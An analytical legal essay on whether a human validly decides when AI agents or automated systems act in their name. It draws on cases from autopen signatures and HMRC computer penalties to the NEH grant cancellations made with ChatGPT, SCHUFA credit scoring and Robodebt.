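An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether a president who had decided to approve a bill could have a subordinate sign it with one. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005), an opinion from the department's legal advisers, concluded that he could, but stressed that he could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The opinion relied on old English and American cases about signatures. In 1701, for instance, Chief Justice Holt held that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as if he had endorsed it himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* reported that President Obama later planned to have his signature put on a bill while he was abroad.

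This is roughly the reverse of *Pintarich*, where Celantano produced a document without reaching the conclusion in it. Here the president reaches the conclusion and somebody else produces the document. A signature is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether the person named made a decision. The purchasing officer can let software put her name on an order for chairs that she has considered, and signing an order by hand would not make it her decision if she had never considered it.

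A later dispute about the autopen concerns clemency. In 2025 President Trump declared in a post that a batch of pardons from President Biden's last days in office was void. The Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, discussed the post alongside the 2005 opinion. Biden told The New York Times that he had made every decision. He and his aides said that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria, not each name. The dispute was still going in August 2026, when *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported on internal emails that showed Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through the department's pardon office. The emails are evidence about how carefully staff prepared the grants, but they do not settle whether Biden decided on them.

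If Biden's account is right, the grants to large groups also raise the question of whether a person who approves criteria has decided the cases that meet them. British tax tribunals have considered this question at length.

### Tax penalties issued by computer

Khan Properties filed its company tax return about six weeks late. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, sent a penalty notice that included the words "I attach" but named no officer. The statute let an authorised officer impose a penalty of whatever amount was "in his opinion" correct or appropriate, according to *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*. The tribunal judge held that this required a "flesh and blood human being", as Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports, and that a computer had imposed the penalty on Khan Properties. A computer could issue the notice once an officer had decided on a penalty, as Mazars' *Company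 tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* explains, but HMRC had automated the decision as well.

Two years later the Upper Tribunal (2019) took a less strict view of a different document, the notice that tells someone to file a tax return. The statute required an officer to give the notice. According to four HMRC officers, a team of officers set the criteria for who had to file, a computer searched the database for people who met them, officers checked a sample of 200 cases, and a contractor posted the paper copies. The taxpayers objected that no officer had chosen them. The tribunal held that it was enough for officers to have decided the criteria and left the rest to staff, contractors and machines.

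The two rulings are compatible. An officer who must form an opinion about the right amount has to think about it, but when the only issue is whether a person meets fixed criteria, whoever set the criteria has already done the thinking.

The government did not want to prove this in every appeal. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets HMRC do anything a tax officer could do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Parliament treated the section as having always been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on the point before 11 March 2020. HMRC's *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020) justified the change on the grounds that doing routine tasks by hand was expensive, and said the change would create no new liabilities.

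HMRC assessed Peter Marano for £5,744,219 in tax and charged him a penalty of £574,422 for filing late. Its evidence was little more than computer records that the notices had gone out. The first tribunal inferred that officers must have programmed the system, partly because it did not find it credible that artificial intelligence was running HMRC's computers in 2013. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation and would have allowed Marano's appeal but for section 103. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) that the section had removed any need to prove an officer's involvement, and Marano lost.

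Section 103 is little help to anyone using an AI agent. It covers only tax. Travers Smith's *Section 103* (2020) had read it as allowing HMRC to use artificial intelligence, but Lady Justice Asplin said in *Marano* that Parliament did not intend this. Both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and she left open whether the section would cover a process with no human involvement.

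### What a person decides by setting a goal

Suppose the purchasing officer tells the council's agent to order ten tonnes of a particular grade of road salt from the cheapest approved supplier whenever the depot has less than twenty tonnes left. She has, in effect, decided on each order that follows, much as HMRC's officers decided who should receive a notice. But if the agent buys another grade, she did not decide on that order.

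Now suppose she tells the agent to keep the depot ready for winter at a sensible cost. She has decided that the council should have salt, but not which grade or how much, or whether faster delivery is worth a higher price. The agent decides those things. If it buys £4,800 of the wrong grade, nobody with power to buy salt will have decided which grade to buy.

A rough check is to ask whether two careful clerks with the same instruction and the same facts would place the same order. Every instruction leaves room for some differences, such as which delivery slot to book, so the check counts only differences on matters the council expects the officer to judge. An instruction can also stop covering the necessary choices partway through a task. If every approved supplier runs out of salt, the agent might adjust its plan and find a new supplier, but the officer's rule never covered that choice,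 so the agent needs to go back to her.

The officer may have decided to accept whatever the agent chose. That would be enough for someone booking a holiday, but it is a decision about the agent, not about salt. A manager who tells a human buyer to use his judgement can rely on the buyer to decide, if the buyer has the power to do so. The agent has no such power, so its choice cannot replace the decision about salt that the officer did not make.

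When she told the agent to answer routine letters from suppliers, she likewise reached no conclusion about a firm that cannot pay its wages. For that firm's request, and for each of the week's 400 orders, the council must be able to say whether someone with the power to decide reached a conclusion, either on that matter or on a rule that settles it.

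## When the named person adopts someone else's decision

Suppose the council's finance director tells the purchasing officer to refuse a small supplier's hardship request. She has read the request and would have granted it, but she does as he says. She has the power to decide, knows what she is refusing and means to refuse it. A court would probably still hold the refusal unlawful, because the decision was really the director's. Lawyers call it dictation when a decision-maker adopts someone else's decision in place of her own.

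Dictation is harder to spot than unlawful delegation. When the London dock board let its port manager suspend dockers, anyone could see that the manager was suspending them. Under dictation, the authorized person signs the letter, so the file looks regular. The file will look just as regular when an AI agent recommends a decision and an officer approves it.

### The cases on dictation

H. Lavender & Son wanted to dig gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. The minister explained in his decision letter that his policy was not to release such land for mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture did object, so the appeal failed. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister could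 give the objection great weight, but he had treated it as final and so let the Minister of Agriculture decide an appeal that Parliament had given to the housing minister.

The housing minister chose the policy himself, without being bullied, and his colleague presumably knew more about farmland than he did. This makes *Lavender* the most useful of the cases for thinking about AI agents, which rarely threaten anyone and often know more than the person relying on them. An officer who refuses every hardship request that an agent scores below 40 is doing much the same thing as the minister.

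Courts sometimes allow one body to rely on another's verdict. The Audit Commission used to grade English councils, and under its rules a council could be rated no higher than "weak" if a separate inspectorate had given its social services no stars. vLex's *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* records that Mr Justice Walker referred to *Lavender* when Ealing council challenged its rating. Ealing won before Walker, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2005. The Commission had decided for itself how much a failure in social care should count, and it could rely on the inspectorate's judgment of whether there had been one. The housing minister in *Lavender* had a different task, because he had to decide whether one company could dig on one site.

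In the Australian case of *R v Anderson, ex parte Ipec-Air* (1965), a freight company needed permission from the Director-General of Civil Aviation to import aircraft. He refused because government policy favoured the two main airlines. The judges of the High Court disagreed about whether he had done his job. Justice Kitto accepted that the policy was relevant, but thought that the Director-General had to reach his own conclusion and had merely carried out the government's. Justice Windeyer thought it proper for a senior public servant to follow government policy on such a question. They disagreed partly about the purpose of the office. An official has less room to adopt someone else's decision the more the legislature wants that official's independent view.

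*Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959) shows what can happen to the person who gives the order. Frank Roncarelli ran a licensed restaurant in Montreal and had posted bail for several hundred fellow Jehovah's Witnesses arrested for distributing religious literature. The manager of the Quebec Liquor Commission, who controlled the licence, consulted Maurice Duplessis, the province's premier and attorney general. Duplessis told him to cancel the licence and never to grant Roncarelli another. The restaurant closed within months.

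The Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay about C$33,000 in damages himself. The majority found that his instruction had caused the cancellation, and his offices did not protect him because neither gave him any power over liquor licences. Duplessis had set out to punish a man for doing something lawful. A manager who orders staff to follow an AI agent's recommendations is in a much stronger position than Duplessis if the manager honestly believes that the software chooses better than the staff do, even if the resulting decisions turn out to be invalid.

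### Where advice stops

A decision-maker may give advice great weight and follow it every time. If the officer asks the council's highways engineer which grade of salt works at minus ten degrees, she would be foolish to overrule him on a hunch, but she is still deciding what to buy. She can ask him why he recommends that grade, notice that he has assumed the wrong road surface, or choose a cheaper grade because the depot is nearly full.

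The engineer's advice becomes dictation when she no longer thinks she could reject it. How often she agrees with him is weak evidence of this, because people may follow both good and domineering advisers nearly every time. Their disagreements are more revealing, but the record usually contains none, because people who expect to lose an argument tend not to start it. A recent American case is unusually informative because the official whose name was on the letters did object, in writing, the day before most of the cancellations took effect.

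### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant-holders learned that they had lost their funding, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued. On 7 May 2026 they won *American Council of Learned Societies v National Endowment for the Humanities* in the federal district court in New York. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes the cancellations as the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

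Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to make grants. Except for small grants, the chairperson normally has to wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving official who has also been acting chairman, testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them. He could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in roughly two decades, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms.

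The pressure to cancel came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump set up within his executive office in January 2025. Two of its staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. NEH staff had already rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president's executive orders targeted.

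Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked not applicable. He entered the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT one at a time, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

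ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promoted diversity. It answered yes for a series of talks on Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. The wording of the question probably explains some of this. Almost anything in the humanities relates to diversity "at all", and a sentence of 120 characters leaves little room to express doubt. Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists of grants to cancel.

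### What the acting chairman could do about it

Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate way to pick grants to cancel. When he was shown examples at his deposition, he agreed that several rationales made no sense.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that there was pressure "from the top" and that he and Cavanaugh would prefer McDonald to stay on their side. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied the next day that if a rationale showed a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it and they should let it continue. He added: "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision."

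Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only around 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Fox sent the notices from an email address outside the agency. Each notice ended with McDonald's typed signature. He had not typed it himself, but he had let Fox and Cavanaugh use his name.

McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon held that no reasonable factfinder could accept this, given the emails and the rest of his testimony. He could not explain, for example, why one grant about the Revolutionary era in Virginia had survived when others like it had not. She decided this without a trial, which a judge may do only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. An appeal court might give more weight to sworn testimony from the man who held the power, but his own email is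 very hard to reconcile with that testimony.

### The ruling on DOGE's power

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* presents the case mainly as one about free speech. For the question of who decided, McMahon's holding that the cancellations were ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of the people who made them, is more important.

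Claims of this sort rarely succeed in American courts when no statute expressly provides for them. Plaintiffs must show that Congress has not barred review, that they have no other adequate way to challenge the decision, and that the officials plainly exceeded their powers. In July 2025 McMahon found that these plaintiffs were unlikely to do so on the evidence then available. She changed her mind after seeing the emails and depositions that emerged later.

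On the last requirement, she reasoned that Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and that a president cannot create such a power by executive order. The orders the government relied on gave DOGE's staff only the job of advising agency heads. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". Yet DOGE's staff drew up the lists, overruled the chairman and sent the letters. McDonald's signature, she wrote, "did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision".

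DOGE would have had no more power to cancel the grants if Fox had sorted them by hand instead of using ChatGPT. ChatGPT also played no part in the stated reason for some of the cancellations. DOGE marked 1,057 of the grants as DEI and ended most of the rest simply because the previous administration had awarded them.

An English court would probably have treated the same events as dictation and asked whether McDonald had used his power, whereas McMahon asked whether Fox and Cavanaugh had any power. Both questions lead to the same result on these facts, but they would lead to different results if McDonald had read the list, shared the president's priorities and cancelled the grants himself. DOGE's lack of power would then matter much less. The grant-holders would have had to argue that, as McMahon strongly suggests, the chairman's own powers did not extend to mass cancellation, or rely on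 the Constitution.

### The ruling on ChatGPT

McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them, and the Fifth by sorting them by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. The government argued that if anybody had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT.

She rejected this argument. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it. She held that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications in their official acts, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes, and the government cannot treat them as the work of an independent actor. Fox had also defended some of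 the answers under oath. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because it focused "on a singular race".

The ruling is narrower than it may sound. McMahon did not hold that officials may never use an AI system to sort grants, or that they must reject some minimum share of its answers. She also did not decide whether cancelling grants in bulk, without considering them individually, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agencies. Of the plaintiffs' claims, that one came closest to the question of whether a chatbot's one-line answer is a good enough basis for an official decision. The Supreme Court's recent orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear the claim, and the plaintiffs did not need it to win.

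Together, these holdings mean that an organisation can be answerable for what its AI system did even if it never made a lawful decision. The court held that DOGE's choices were not valid decisions of the NEH, but it still treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own acts. If the council's agent turns down hardship requests from suppliers with foreign names, and the officer passes the refusals on unread, the council could face a discrimination claim over refusals that it never validly made.

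The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, last updated on 27 August, lists no stay of the ruling. On 5 August the judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money in case the writers' lawyers become entitled to fees from it. They had asked for 15%. The Supreme Court has declined to hear a case about cancelled research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. That refusal sets no precedent, so it does not determine how the Second Circuit will rule.

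McMahon's order requires the government to withdraw the notices and forbids it to give them any effect. It does not require immediate payment. The NEH can still end a grant in future on lawful, individual grounds, but the chairperson must actually make that decision.

### When a credit score is the decision

European data protection law addresses the same problem by giving rights to the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced.

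The EU Court of Justice closed much of that loophole in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

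The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the score, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

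Later rulings have applied this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula was not enough. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public body in December 2023. The national employment service planned to use a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that affected the help they would get. A lower court had accepted the plan because human advisers would make the final decision. The higher court set that ruling aside because leaving the final decision to advisers was not enough if the program's result determined the group in practice.

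The rule in *SCHUFA* resembles the law on dictation but covers more cases, since a loan officer may draw strongly on a score while being entirely free to ignore it. It is also milder, because such a decision is not automatically void. The decision may still be lawful if, for example, the person it affects has explicitly consented or a statute permits it, as long as there are safeguards. "Draws strongly" is rather vague, and the court left national judges to decide what counts.

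The ruling would give the purchasing officer's council limited guidance. It came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, although the rules in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Data protection law also protects only individuals, so a sole trader whose hardship request the agent had scored could use it, but a limited company could not.

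### Following a system that knows more

An obvious objection is that if an AI agent has compared 10,000 quotations and the officer has seen 50, she shows good judgement by following it. If she has to form her own view, she may replace a better answer with a worse one just to show that she took part. People sensibly defer to pharmacists, surveyors and weather forecasts all the time, and nobody accuses them of giving up their autonomy.

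Adopting someone else's decision is often right. The chairs who took their council's advice more than nine times in ten were using their judgement, because they knew how the council worked and had reason to trust it. The officer can do the same with an agent. If she has checked its price comparisons for six months and found them better than her own, relying on them is her own judgement about prices, based on evidence.

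But a system has to know more about the question she has to decide. ChatGPT may know a great deal about American history, but Fox asked it whether a short description related at all to a term he had not defined. He did not ask whether a grant-holder had broken the grant's conditions or whether a project had scholarly value. Likewise, an agent's forecast that a supplier will probably survive the month without early payment may be excellent advice on one part of the decision, but the council's policy may also require somebody to consider whether the firm's workers will go unpaid this Friday.

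Her reasons for trusting the agent can also stop applying. A price comparison that has worked for six months may fail the week a supplier changes its pack sizes, so an officer who defers sensibly needs some chance of noticing. The housing minister in *Lavender* had ruled this out in advance by adopting a policy that gave him no occasion to find out whether the agricultural objection was weak on a particular site.

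The officer needs information and time to be able to depart from a recommendation. For a hardship request, she needs the facts about the firm and some idea of what the agent's score measures. The agent's own case for its recommendation is a poor substitute, because it will usually leave out whatever the agent missed. Spending three minutes on each of 400 orders would take her 20 hours a week, and she also has letters to answer.

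She also needs the standing to say no. Suppose the council requires a written justification and a manager's signature whenever she rejects a recommendation but nothing when she accepts one, or her annual appraisal counts each rejection as a delay. Either practice makes refusal hard enough that her agreement is weak evidence of what she thinks, even though the agent has not dictated her decision and the people who designed the process may not have meant to. A council that wanted her judgement could make the two choices equally easy and tell her in writing that she may reject a recommendation on her own assessment.

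McDonald could see that some of the rationales were nonsense, and he said so, but he could not stop the cancellations. A better explanation of the lists would not have changed that. The purchasing officer can stop any order with a click, but she has only a score to go on and several hundred orders waiting, so she has no basis for choosing which to stop. Making orders easier to stop would not help her supplier. Anyone examining a decision made on an AI agent's recommendation therefore has to ask both whether the named person was free to refuse and whether she had enough information and time to decide whether to refuse.

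## When a rule set in advance decides every case

A small roofing firm asks the town council to pay a £3,000 invoice early, because a fraud has frozen its bank account and wages are due on Friday. Last spring the purchasing officer instructed the council's AI agent to turn down every request for early payment, so it turns this one down. The refusal is the officer's own decision, not one that somebody dictated to her, but she made it months before the request arrived. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, which means deciding cases by a rule set in advance without considering the particulars of each one.

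### A wharf and some gas cylinders

The company Kynoch owned land beside the Thames and needed the Port of London Authority's permission to build a deep-water wharf. The Authority refused because Parliament had given it the job of providing such facilities. In *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd* (1919), the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because the Authority had considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that a body may adopt a policy, tell an applicant about it and refuse him unless his case is exceptional, as long as it hears him. It may not adopt a rule of refusing to hear any application of a certain kind, whoever makes it.

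The House of Lords made the test easier to satisfy in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act said the Board of Trade "may" give businesses grants towards new machinery and plant, normally 20% of the cost. The Board made a rule of paying nothing on items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so the rule could have cost it more than £800,000.

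Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A large department that has handled many similar applications will almost certainly have a precise policy, and it may keep to that policy if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It doesn't have to hold an oral hearing. The Board had done enough because its officials had carefully considered everything the company told them.

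A public body can therefore comply by reading the letter and refusing the request. Wandsworth council did not meet even this low standard. Its social services committee had resolved not to provide accommodation for families with young children if the housing authority considered them intentionally homeless. CASCAIDr's *Attorney General ex rel Tilley v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2017) explains that the resolution was invalid because it allowed no exceptions, and so prevented proper consideration of any particular child's circumstances.

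### The case for treating everyone alike

Fixed rules have advantages. Viscount Dilhorne, another of the judges in *British Oxygen*, pointed out that publishing the £25 limit spared businesses the expense of hopeless applications. He also rejected the company's argument that its bulk purchases should be exempt from the limit, because a firm that bought the same cylinders in small numbers would then get nothing. He doubted whether Bankes's words suited a scheme like this, since it seemed to him "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider applications that were bound to fail.

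Exceptions can also make treatment arbitrary. They tend to go to people who write persuasive letters, employ a solicitor or know the official. Two roofing firms with empty accounts might get different answers on the same afternoon, whereas refusing both would at least treat them equally. Miller (2023), who investigates complaints about public bodies as the New South Wales Ombudsman, accepts in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that automation may make decisions more consistent and reduce the effect of individual bias.

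However, *Kynoch* requires a body to listen, not to give way. The officer can make exceptions consistently by recording why she helped one firm and applying that reason to the next firm in the same position. Dilhorne's point is also weaker where cases vary. One £20 cylinder is much like another, so the Board had little to learn from the next application. But firms run out of money for many reasons, and whoever wrote the early-payment rule cannot have thought of them all.

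Miller adds a constitutional argument. When Parliament gives an official discretion, it accepts that fixed rules cannot settle every outcome in advance. An official who then adopts a rigid rule of her own reintroduces the kind of rule Parliament chose not to impose.

### Instructions that are too tight or too loose

People give AI agents most of their instructions in advance. A deployer writes a system prompt, which the model receives before it starts any task. The deployer or the user may also set a spending limit, an allow list of approved suppliers or a deny list of forbidden ones. A standing rule allows or forbids a whole class of actions, or requires the agent to refer them back for a decision. These instructions resemble an official's policy because the person who writes them has not yet seen the cases.

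Most such instructions are harmless. A limit of £5,000 per contract cannot fetter the officer's discretion, because she has no power to go above £5,000. A deny list of suppliers with fraud convictions is no worse than the £25 limit, provided a firm can write to say the council has confused it with another. A private person who tells an agent never to book a hotel above £150 can be as rigid as he likes. The law of fettering matters when an instruction settles something that another person is entitled to have somebody consider.

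The officer's instruction to refuse all early payment therefore defeats the council's policy on hardship requests. The roofers get a courteous refusal within seconds, and no human learns why they asked. The fault is in the instruction, and it would be the same if a clerk had followed it. The officer could largely correct it by telling the agent to send her any request that gives a reason the rule doesn't cover.

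Suppose she goes to the other extreme and tells the agent to "handle hardship requests fairly". Now it can help the roofers, but first it has to decide whether unpaid wages matter more than an unpaid tax bill, whether a firm qualifies if its own bad management caused the trouble, and how much the council can afford in early payments each month. These are policy questions that nobody at the council has answered. If the agent answers them consistently, the council has a policy that no one adopted or read, and that could change when the developer updates the model. If its answers vary from week to week, suppliers get the arbitrary treatment that rules are supposed to prevent.

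A broad power is not unlawful in itself. Lord Reid found no guidance in the 1966 Act on when the Board should pay a grant, yet he upheld the Board's discretion. But Parliament had given that discretion to a government department, which had to report to Parliament every year on how it administered the Act. The purchasing agent has no such power, so the loose instruction is closer to unlawful delegation than to fettering.

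The officer could instead decide the common cases herself. She might tell the agent to pay any invoice under £500 early if the supplier shows that wages are due within a week, to refuse requests that give no reason, and to send her everything else. The agent would then make little policy itself, and the roofers' letter would reach her.

### When the software can read the letter

Older automated systems could not take in information their designers had not planned for. If an online form has no box for a frozen bank account, the applicant cannot explain the problem, and the program could not use the explanation anyway. A language model can read the roofers' letter, recognise that it is unusual and explain why. That removes one cause of rigidity and weakens some of the arguments against automating discretion.

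Miller reports the view of Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, that "expert systems" may help an official to exercise a discretion but should not exercise it themselves. He concludes that, in practice, public bodies cannot fully automate discretionary decisions under current Australian law. The Human Technology Institute (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, would also rule out automation that exercises or unduly influences a discretion, except in exceptional circumstances. A model that understands letters is a fair answer to these positions as far as they rest on the rigidity of software. But Miller also insists that the official who holds a discretion must keep and use it, and making the model more perceptive does not meet that requirement.

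The model therefore cures the fettering if it passes the letter to the officer and points out what is unusual, and it may do so better than an overworked clerk would. If it grants or refuses the exception itself, it is exercising a discretion that it cannot hold. Even if the roofers are happy with the result, the council still hasn't considered their request.

Deciding that a letter contains nothing new also requires judgement, much like the filtering in *Davis*. The council can presumably let the agent recognise a request that repeats last week's, but the officer may never see the letters that the agent wrongly treats as ordinary. She could have the agent refer every request that mentions wages or insolvency, regardless of how it assesses the merits, and she could read a random sample of the refusals herself. Hardship requests are probably far rarer than the week's 400 orders, so she might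 read them all.

### How Robodebt worked

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to.

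Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the tax year. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother.

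The scheme's main defect was that it had no legal basis. The Social Security Act required a different way of calculating income, and an annual average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court made an order, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The Solicitor-General had advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages, cancelled those it had raised and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected.

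Robodebt was therefore not strictly a case of fettering. Whether someone owes a debt is a question of law and fact, and allowing more exceptions would not have made the averaging rule lawful. The arithmetic did not need AI, and a clerk dividing incomes by 26 on paper would have raised the same unlawful debts. Services Australia, which now runs the welfare system, lists a "manual intervention process" among the scheme's successive versions.

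Automation allowed the government to apply the rule to so many people. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the original proposal linked averaging to an online process, which would make 866,857 interventions possible and save about A$1 billion. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing the system as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until a human changed them. The government also left the checking to the people accused. An extract from the Commission's report on the website of Self-Employed Australia criticises the government for expecting recipients to establish what they had earned up to five years earlier, when nobody had given them any reason to expect this.

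### Who knew, and who answered

In 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, went ahead. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated public complaints and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued for more than two years after that.

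In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate them. It reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and it published its findings in March 2026.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, or tried to, partly by leaving the 2014 advice out of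 her department's response. The Commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted over these findings, because a criminal court could not hear their admissions to the investigators and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both findings concern what the two told other officials, not who was responsible for the decision to raise debts by averaging or for any particular debt.

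### Whether anyone could make an exception

Some people got an independent hearing. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept averaging everyone else's income. Allens Hub (2023), a research centre at the University of New South Wales, said there was no functional appeals process. That is too strong for the people who won their appeals, but it fairly describes the scheme as a whole.

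An unusual case can show someone with the power to change a rule that the rule is wrong for everybody. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance decisions. The council could do something similar on a small scale. If three suppliers report frozen accounts in a month, the officer should probably change the rule as well as help the three suppliers.

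Human review does little for an applicant if the reviewer can only repeat the process. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that, under some current Australian programs, a reviewer who disagrees with an automated decision can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is accurate, the applicant can reach a person, but that person has no power over the result.

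Anyone examining the council's refusal should therefore ask whether an exceptional case could have reached someone able to treat it differently. For the roofers, that person would be an officer who could read their letter and release the £3,000 before Friday.

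## What a credential or mandate proves

When the council's AI agent orders road salt, the purchasing system accepts or rejects the order by checking a credential, a digital token that proves what its holder may do. The token's design determines how much anyone can later learn about whose authority the agent used and how far that authority extended.

### Borrowing the officer's login

The quickest way to connect the agent is to give it the officer's password or a copy of her browser's open login session. The purchasing system then treats every order from the agent as hers. Engineers call this impersonation. The logs often show no difference between what an agent did and what its user did, as South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

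If the wrong salt arrives, the log shows only that the officer ordered it at 2.14 p.m. Even if she was in a meeting at the time, she can't use the log to show that the agent placed the order. The agent also gets all of her access, including any power to change a supplier's bank details, which it doesn't need to buy salt.

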